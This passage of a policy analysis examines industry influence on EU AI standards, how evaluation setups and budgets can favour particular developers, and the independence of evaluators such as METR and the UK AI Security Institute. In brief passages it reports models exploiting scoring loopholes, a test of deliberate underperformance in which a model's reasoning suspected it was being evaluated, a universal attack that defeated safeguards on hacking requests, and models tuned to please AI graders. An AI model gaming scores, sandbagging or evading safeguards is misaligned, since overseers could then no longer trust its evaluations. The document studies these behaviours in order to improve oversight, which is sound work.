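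Anjinho wrote again in April 2026 that important issues remained, especially access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). The decision came on 25 November. According to its summary (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)), Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. Anjinho nevertheless suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and the headline of the news release two days later was about these suggestions (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for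 AI* (2026)).

The Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission, but it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, and the Commission could supervise the committee properly even if companies dominated it.

### A dispute over quality management

The best evidence about companies' influence on the content of the standards concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who worked on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European standard.

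The companies had an obvious interest in the proposal, because a firm already organised around ISO/IEC 42001 would have had little left to do, while a competitor with a different system would have had to change it. There was also a reasonable argument for the proposal, since a firm that sells in many countries would rather meet one standard than several, and its customers might prefer that too.

But the international standard used "risk" to mean risks to the organisation, while the Act meant risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified disabled applicants, and fixing it would cost €3 million. A firm using the standard's meaning could weigh the €3 million against its likely losses from lawsuits and bad publicity, and decide not to fix the tool. Under the Act's meaning, it would have to consider the harm to the applicants first.

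The companies lost this argument. Experts on JTC 21 went through the company-edited international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest, and the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's requirement. The result is EN 18286.

The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted such delays, and the companies did benefit when the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. But nobody has shown that they planned the delay, and JTC 21 had other reasons to be slow, including that writing technical standards for fundamental rights was new.

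International texts may have had more influence elsewhere in JTC 21's work. In late 2024 more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international standards, and six worked for companies. An editor employed by IBM can still write a fair test, so checking for bias would require comparing successive drafts with each company's comments. IEEE's published minutes make this partly possible for its driving standard, but CEN-CENELEC's rules prevent outsiders from doing it for JTC 21. There is therefore fairly good evidence that attendance was unequal but little evidence that clauses are biased, partly because of this secrecy.

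### Standards written by the Commission

If the standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" instead, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use this power more. Under their proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, CEN and CENELEC would continue to write standards that make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting where providers' interests conflict directly with other people's, or where the subject is politically contentious.

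Yeung and Shaw argue that the present process lacks adequate public scrutiny and accountability, which lets well-resourced companies shape standards to suit themselves. Engineers may be well placed to choose the shape of a plug, for instance, but how much bias a hiring tool may have is a decision about people's rights. A company could win that decision in a closed committee without the applicants ever hearing about it. Under common specifications, a public authority would have to consult openly and answer for the result. (Shaw also has a professional interest in this area, as an accredited assessor of AI ethics.)

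The line between the tracks would be hard to draw. For example, a limit on how often a medical AI misses a tumour protects health, but the AI may still miss more tumours in women than in men. Yeung and Shaw accept that somebody still has to work out the criteria. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has suggested a smaller role for common specifications, covering only the safety and rights concerns that the ordinary standards miss.

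Opponents of common specifications worry about trade. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called them potentially powerful tools for protectionism, because the Commission could use them to override international standards and firms would have to follow them to sell in Europe. The warning about protectionism is fair, since officials can favour European firms just as a committee can favour Microsoft. The claim that firms would have to follow the specifications is overstated for the AI Act, which lets a provider use another solution if it can justify that solution as at least equivalent.

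There is also the practical objection that the Commission would need people who know how to test these systems, and many of them work for the companies. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and valued the consensus that standards bodies achieve, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recognises that late standards have left firms with uncertainty and higher costs, which is the strongest practical case for a fallback. Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy use of the Commission's powers could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

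The Commission has since proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standards bodies. The technology group OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has already tried a more public drafting process for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act imposes separate duties on their developers, with extra ones for the most powerful models, which may pose "systemic risks". No European standard covered these duties, so the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard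 is available.

The independent experts wrote the text, but companies had better access to them than other participants did. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the developers would do most of the work.

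The chairs published their drafts, so outsiders can trace how individual provisions changed, which they cannot do at JTC 21. Two changes made before the final text of July 2025 stand out.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the first draft's list of systemic risks | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Outside assessment before release | The third draft required outside assessments of systemic risk, with an exception for models that were safe enough | Outside tests of the model, unless it is similar in safety to an earlier one or the developer cannot find a qualified tester |

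The four remaining risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Most of these were already in the companies' own safety frameworks, so the shorter list suited them. It also addressed their general complaint that the drafts went beyond the Act. But the chairs had a legal reason to shorten the list. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. Developers must still look for risks to fundamental rights, though they have more freedom to decide that a risk is not systemic.

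The companies got only part of what they wanted on outside testing. Google publicly criticised the testing requirement early in 2025. The chairs kept the requirement but narrowed it, and the final exceptions are generous. A developer that advertises for testers for 20 working days and finds nobody qualified may release its model without outside testing, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty. The exception for similar models also helps established developers, because they can compare a new model with their own earlier ones. A newcomer would need to know a competitor's model in similar detail, which is easiest if the competitor has released the weights.

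These changes are better evidence of influence than a count of participants, since the text moved in the direction companies had asked for. But they don't prove it, because the chairs may have found the companies' arguments persuasive or worried that too few developers would sign a stricter code.

The idea for the code's central document also came from the companies. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the first draft. The chairs added other duties. The eighth commitment requires a developer to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this commitment,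 finds parallels in other safety-critical industries, so not all of the code's ideas came from AI companies.

Most of the large Western developers signed the code. The Commission's list of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show that it complies in some other way. Its refusal suggests that the companies did not simply write the code for themselves. However, Google signed despite its objections, and may have decided that the cost of complying with the final version was acceptable.

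In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still lobbying for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, according to Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. If CEN and CENELEC later write a standard for general-purpose models, developers could rely on it instead of the code. Under the present rules, the people drafting the standard would decide matters such as outside testing in meetings whose minutes the public cannot read.

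## How an AI evaluation standard can favour some developers

Anyone who writes a standard for testing frontier models has to decide which version of a model to test, what tools to give it and when to stop trying. These choices can change a score by tens of percentage points, and they affect some companies' scores more than others'.

Leading AI developers build broadly similar models, so a standard is more likely to favour some of them because of how they offer and test their models than because of the kind of neural network they use. The developer of a closed service such as ChatGPT can quickly block a user or repair a safeguard, while the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people have downloaded it. Some companies release a model on its own, and others add filters that check each request and answer. Some models write out reasoning that an evaluator can read. A large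 company can also easily pay for test runs that a start-up could not afford.

Developers also want different results from different tests. On a public leaderboard, a company wants its model to look as capable as possible. But if a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the company benefits from a low score. A testing rule that lowers scores can therefore hurt a company on the leaderboard but help it avoid the extra safeguards.

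### What each clause decides

The invented clauses below belong to a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score suits the developer.

| Part of the standard | Possible wording | Whom it helps | Safety reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Test the service as customers receive it | Closed services with strong filters | Most people who misuse the model will face the same filters |
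| Test setup | Give every model the same simple tools | Developers whose models lose most without their own tools | Differences in score come from the models |
| Effort | Stop each attempt after 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) | Developers whose models improve most with longer runs | More outside laboratories can afford to repeat the test |
| Metric | Count only tasks solved at the first attempt | Developers of cheap models that succeed after many attempts | It measures reliable ability |
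| Threshold | No more than five points above the best model on sale | Developers of models close to the current best | A model adds little risk if people can already buy its equal |
| Accepted safeguards | The developer must be able to withdraw access | Closed services | The developer can stop misuse after finding a flaw |
| Repeat testing | Test again after every change | Developers that update rarely or have a large test department | A small change can weaken a safeguard |

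Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed how much a result can depend on whether evaluators test a model or the service built around it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. It flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluators therefore reported separate comparisons for tasks that Fable 5 did alone and tasks where Opus contributed. Testing the two models together is reasonable because that is what customers get. But a thief who stole the model's weights would get Fable 5 without the filters, and a test of the service would reveal little about what the thief could do with it.

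The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks at $100 an attempt, and another solves 5% at $5 an attempt. The first looks eight times as dangerous by success rate. But an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked cares about the average cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. That is $250 for the first model and $100 for the second. With $100, the attacker could try the second model twenty times and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for a single attempt with the first.

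Some tests use another AI model to grade the answers, which can favour models that are good at pleasing graders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models, thought OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at this and warned that an answer that pleases a grader may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

The threshold in the table has a different weakness, in that it can rise with each release. If the best model on sale answers 30% of a set of dangerous questions, the standard permits the next one to answer 35%, and the one after that 40%. After six such releases, the best score could double to 60% even if every developer obeyed the standard.

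### One model with two scores

The best-documented case of a test setup changing a ranking comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human. ARC-AGI-3 tests capability, and no developer has to pass it to sell a model, but a safety test that lets a model act over many steps would have the same problem.

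In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed ARC Prize's setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

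The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored. That comparison was unfair to Anthropic, because Opus 5 was tested on a different set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish, and GPT-5.6 scored lower on those games. If the two settings had raised its score there in the same proportion, it would have scored about 22%, below Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5 might also have scored higher at another level of reasoning effort, but ARC Prize had time to test only one, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

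François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out any setup built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every paying developer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model ran with different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes scores for two setups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides what to write in its notes. The adapted one uses the memory features that the model's developer has built. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score without naming the setup.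 The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published both figures the same day.

In November the choice of setup changed which company came first.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% | 97.72%, probably |

Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% mixes two tests, because Astra's score is from an adapted setup and Fable's is from the standard one. Fable leads by about nine points on the standard setup, and Astra probably leads by about two on the adapted one. The second comparison uses Fable's 97.72% from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't describe the setup, but the score is so far above 79% that Anthropic's model presumably had an adapted setup too. Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's two scores for Astra, and Fable's 79% comes from another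 review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Suppose these had been hacking tasks, and a safety standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 75%. Under the standard setup, Anthropic would have had to add the safeguards but OpenAI would not, even though Astra could do every task with the memory features that OpenAI sells to its customers. The setup that made OpenAI's model look weak on a leaderboard would have favoured OpenAI in a safety test.

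ARC Prize has shown the effect on scores, but nothing suggests that it meant to favour Anthropic. It used the standard setup for a sensible reason, that a truly general intelligence should manage its own notes. Anthropic's models can also gain from a better setup, as OpenAI's do. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a setup that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program and test them. With it, two Claude models together reached about 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 reached 95%. One of the Claude models, Opus 4.8, had scored 1.5% in ARC Prize's own test. Zeng and colleagues designed their setup for these games, which Chollet's rule forbids. When a game went badly, they also reran it with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better score.

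### How much testing costs

GPT-6 Astra's results also show how a spending limit could determine a score. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort on each setup, and the listed costs of the twelve runs total about $359,000. Every run on the standard setup cost more than $26,000, and no run on the adapted setup cost more than $23,500. A $25,000 limit per run would therefore have cut short every run on the standard setup and none on the adapted one. ARC Prize itself used to have a $10,000 limit. After Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit over 55 games, ARC Prize announced a cap on the cost of each game (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*).

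Stopping early is more dangerous in a safety test than in other tests, because a patient attacker will carry on. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in one of its hacking tests from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. A standard that capped the test at 10 million tokens would have understated the danger.

A limit of 100 million tokens per attempt is expensive. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so 100 million would cost about $800, ignoring discounts and the higher price of output. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $800,000, compared with $80,000 at a limit of 10 million. If the standard makes developers pay, Anthropic could easily afford the difference, but a small company might not be able to afford the test. It would be cheaper to start every model at 10 million tokens and raise the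 limit only for those that come close to the threshold or are still improving quickly.

### OpenAI's proposals for outside testing

OpenAI set out its own approach in May 2026, two months before its complaint about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state first what their test is supposed to show, because the right setup depends on the claim:

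- To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly build.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared setup or a fixed group of setups chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a given kind of attacker could manage.

Under this scheme, both of ARC Prize's setups have a use. The standard one suits a comparison, and the adapted one comes closer to showing what a model can do. Safety thresholds are usually about what a model can do, so an adapted setup would normally be the better choice for a safety standard.

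OpenAI also wants each report to disclose the exact system tested, its tools and safeguards, the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, and how the evaluators drew out its abilities. Evaluators should also explain how they checked for leaked answers, faulty tasks, refusals and cheating. OpenAI gives an example of cheating from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. GPT-5.4 at first seemed to manage tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours when METR's reviewers removed the successes in which the model had exploited a loophole in the scoring.

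The company also gives METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, access to its models' reasoning. Apollo used this to check whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if it was led to believe that a high score might block its release. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this. A standard that required readable reasoning would therefore have a good safety purpose, even though it would favour OpenAI, which already provides it, over a developer whose model does not reason in words.

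OpenAI hopes that the playbook will inform national and international standards, but the playbook leaves the hardest choices to the people who write those standards. It does not specify how large the budget should be, how many successes by cheating should worry a regulator, or what score is too dangerous. The disclosures it calls for are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and it does not specify who decides whether a concern is genuine. A company could withhold the details of a failed safeguard because they would help attackers or because they are embarrassing.

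OpenAI's playbook mentions Codex, the company's own coding tool, as a possible shared setup for comparing coding models. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect and run it. But this suggestion deserves more suspicion because OpenAI develops its models and Codex together. Its models may therefore do better in Codex, while a Claude model may do better in Anthropic's Claude Code. A committee could check this by running each model in both tools and in a third that neither company made. If moving from the neutral tool to Codex added ten points to OpenAI's score and nothing to Anthropic's, Codex would be a biased choice for a leaderboard. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same choice would make Anthropic's model look safer than it is. The playbook includes no such comparison, so the bias is possible but unproven.

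### Who gets to practise on the test

A company can also gain an advantage before the official test begins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this on Chatbot Arena, a site where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies quote in their advertising. The study covered about two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers.

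"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Even if all 27 were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. With a typical random error of ten points, the highest score would be about twenty points too high on average.

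Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. They also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data to measure how much it helped. As the amount increased, the model's win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

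The Arena's operators replied that the study contained factual errors, and they disputed one of its simulations. They also said that every provider was welcome to submit models, and that a company which chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly. That is a fair defence of the rule but a weaker one of the result, because unlimited private tests most help a company that can build 27 versions. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their figures, but Meta's 27 versions are hard to dismiss. The study shows that access was unequal, though how much this changed the final ranking remains disputed.

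The Arena measures user preference, not safety. Private testing would do more harm in a safety test. If a faulty safeguard has a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, a company that can try twenty times in private has an 88% chance of passing at least once. A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to register each attempt in advance and report them all.

### A benchmark that a developer curated

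OpenAI helped to make the SWE-bench Verified test. In the original SWE-bench, made by academic researchers, a model tries to fix real faults in open-source software, and its repairs are then tested. Some tasks were unfair because the description was too vague or the tests rejected correct repairs. In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, 500 of which were kept. OpenAI had a safety reason for removing unfair tasks. It used the benchmark to judge whether its models could work autonomously, and unfair tasks would have made them look less capable than they were.

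The new version roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 16% to 33%. Removing impossible tasks should raise every developer's score, so the increase does not by itself show that the new version favoured OpenAI. OpenAI also gained no lasting lead, as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% that October. Both companies later used the test in their advertising. For some later models, OpenAI reported results on only 477 of the 500 tasks because the others did not run reliably on its systems.

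In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that many of the tasks its models kept failing had faulty tests despite the earlier review, and that models from several companies had been trained on some of the solutions. These are good reasons to retire a benchmark, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI chose the tasks to suit its own models. But OpenAI had paid for the task selection, left some tasks out of its own scores and then called for the benchmark to be retired. A safety standard should not give a company that much control over a test its own products must pass.

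### When a model cannot be recalled

A neutral standard is hardest to write for open-weight models. Suppose a standard required the developer of any model with dangerous abilities to be able to withdraw access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily comply for models whose weights they keep private, but a company that publishes a model's weights could not, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

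The safety reason is strong. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found one attack that got past the safeguards for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI can fix such a flaw for all its users at once, but if an open-weight model had the same flaw, anyone with a copy could keep using it. They might not even need the flaw, since they could retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without any outer filters.

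The clause would also bring closed developers new customers. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so that patient records never leave the building, might have to switch to a closed service or do without. The clause also leaves out a safety advantage of open weights, since outsiders can test them without anyone's permission. ARC Prize at first declined to run its official tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules on keeping data would have exposed its secret questions. It could have avoided this problem with an open-weight model by running it on its own computers. ARC Prize has since published scores for Fable 5 on two older tests but none for ARC-AGI-3.

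A clause requiring developers to be able to withdraw access to their models would benefit closed developers whether or not it made anyone safer, so a committee would have to measure how much protection that ability gives. Testers could take a closed model and an open one of similar ability, and spend $50,000 trying to get each to complete the same 200 dangerous tasks. They would have to get past the closed model's filters and avoid having their accounts blocked, but they could retrain the open model as they liked. If they completed 10% of the tasks with the closed model and 60% with the open one, the clause would be preventing real harm. If the figures were 10% and 12%, it would mostly be protecting closed developers from competition.

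The testers would need to try hard to get the best performance from the open model, because other people will do so after its release. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly less on the standard setup, though the conditions were different. A developer that tests its open-weight model only with simple tools may badly underestimate what others will get out of it.

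The committee should also ask which models are already available. If people can download an equally capable model today, keeping a second one off the market adds little protection, although by this argument each new release would justify the next. Nobody can recall stolen weights or openly released ones, so a committee that was really worried about recall would also require closed developers to guard their weights closely. A standard that banned open weights but barely mentioned theft would suggest that competition had influenced the text.

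A fairer clause would apply to any dangerous model and let the developer choose how to meet it. The developer could show that it can withdraw access, or that skilled testers with a realistic budget could not get the model to do serious harm even after retraining it. A company might meet the second condition by leaving the most dangerous biology out of the training data. Some highly capable open-weight models would still fail, which would be the right result if the tests were sound.

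A clause of this kind might favour closed developers, but that is only a possibility so far, because neither INCITS nor the companies planning SAFA have published a text to check. When drafts appear, readers will easily spot a requirement to be able to withdraw access, but they will find it harder to tell whether the drafters first ran an experiment like the one with the 200 tasks.

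## What makes an evaluator or a standards body independent

An experiment like the 200-task one would settle little if a closed developer ran it, or paid someone else to run it and could withhold an unwelcome result. AI companies now accept, at least in public, that outsiders should check their work, and in the White House accord six of them promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. But an evaluator can be independent in only some respects. For example, a laboratory that no heater maker owns may still use a test that a heater maker wrote, or need a heater maker's permission to publish a failure.

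### Six questions to ask

It helps to ask six separate questions about any evaluator or standards body:

- Who writes the criteria? An honest laboratory that applies the tilt-switch rule will fail the cool heater every time.
- Who pays? A laboratory that gets most of its income from one manufacturer cannot easily afford to lose it.
- Who chooses the evaluator? If manufacturers can pick among ten laboratories, the lenient ones will get more work, even if none of them is dishonest.
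- Who controls access? A manufacturer that supplies the heaters for testing can pick out the best ones and keep its failure records to itself.
- Who may publish? Buyers cannot avoid a dangerous heater if its maker can suppress the report.
- Who can impose consequences? A published failure may change nothing if shops go on selling the heater.

UL does well on some of these. It writes its own criteria, and shops may refuse a product without its label, but the manufacturers it tests pay its fees.

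An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a lot who chooses auditors and how they are paid. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying.

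### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from the non-profit evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

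METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Because METR worked inside Anthropic, it could compare the private and public versions of the company's risk report, which outside readers could not do. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company's private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators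 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers of METR's own work had a similar problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential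 information, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. That ambiguity makes the redactions a more serious problem, because a second reader would help most with ambiguous evidence.

Earlier redactions had mattered less. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions that Anthropic had made in a review of another report. It judged that publishing the redacted passages would have done the company some harm and told the public little more about the risk.

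Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text without the November redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

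Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the hidden pages explain how to train models faster, publishing them could speed up every developer, including careless ones. But sharing them confidentially would not help a rival unless somebody leaked them. The committee could ask the government's AI Security Institute, which already handles secrets from several developers, to read the pages and report on whether they support METR's conclusions.

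Anthropic had the right to veto the whole text of a review that METR published in October, or to redact any part of it, but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review was a lighter exercise based only on the company's internal report. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access much like an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian) that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

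Anthropic had a broader right in the November assessment and could redact any non-public information, perhaps because the work had started in August, before the new terms. If redactions remove as much evidence from the next assessment, the "narrow" categories will be quite wide in practice.

METR is more financially independent. It took no payment for the November work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Donations fund the organisation, and METR's *Updates* reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could therefore afford to lose Anthropic's goodwill, at least financially.

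Critics think other ties matter more. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concluded that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR had too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke its access at will. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement.

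METR's record is reasonable evidence against the concern about friendship. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. People protecting their friends would probably not have published that. But the concern about access remains. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

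Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Besides METR, it is working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Under Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is very large and hardly needs Anthropic to survive, but in December 2025 the two set up a joint business group to sell services based on Claude. Accenture therefore has much to gain from Claude's reputation, which makes it harder to call independent than METR. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised the general concern that developers were selecting who would check them.

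### Tests by the British government

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and is funded by taxpayers, so it has no customers to please. It published the flaw it found in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But OpenAI contributed to that test by supplying the malicious requests that the institute's experts used.

The institute's main weakness is access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September, raising fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. In a written answer in December, the government told Parliament that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*,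 2026). That may well be true of most models, but a developer that can decline testing can withhold the model that most needs it.

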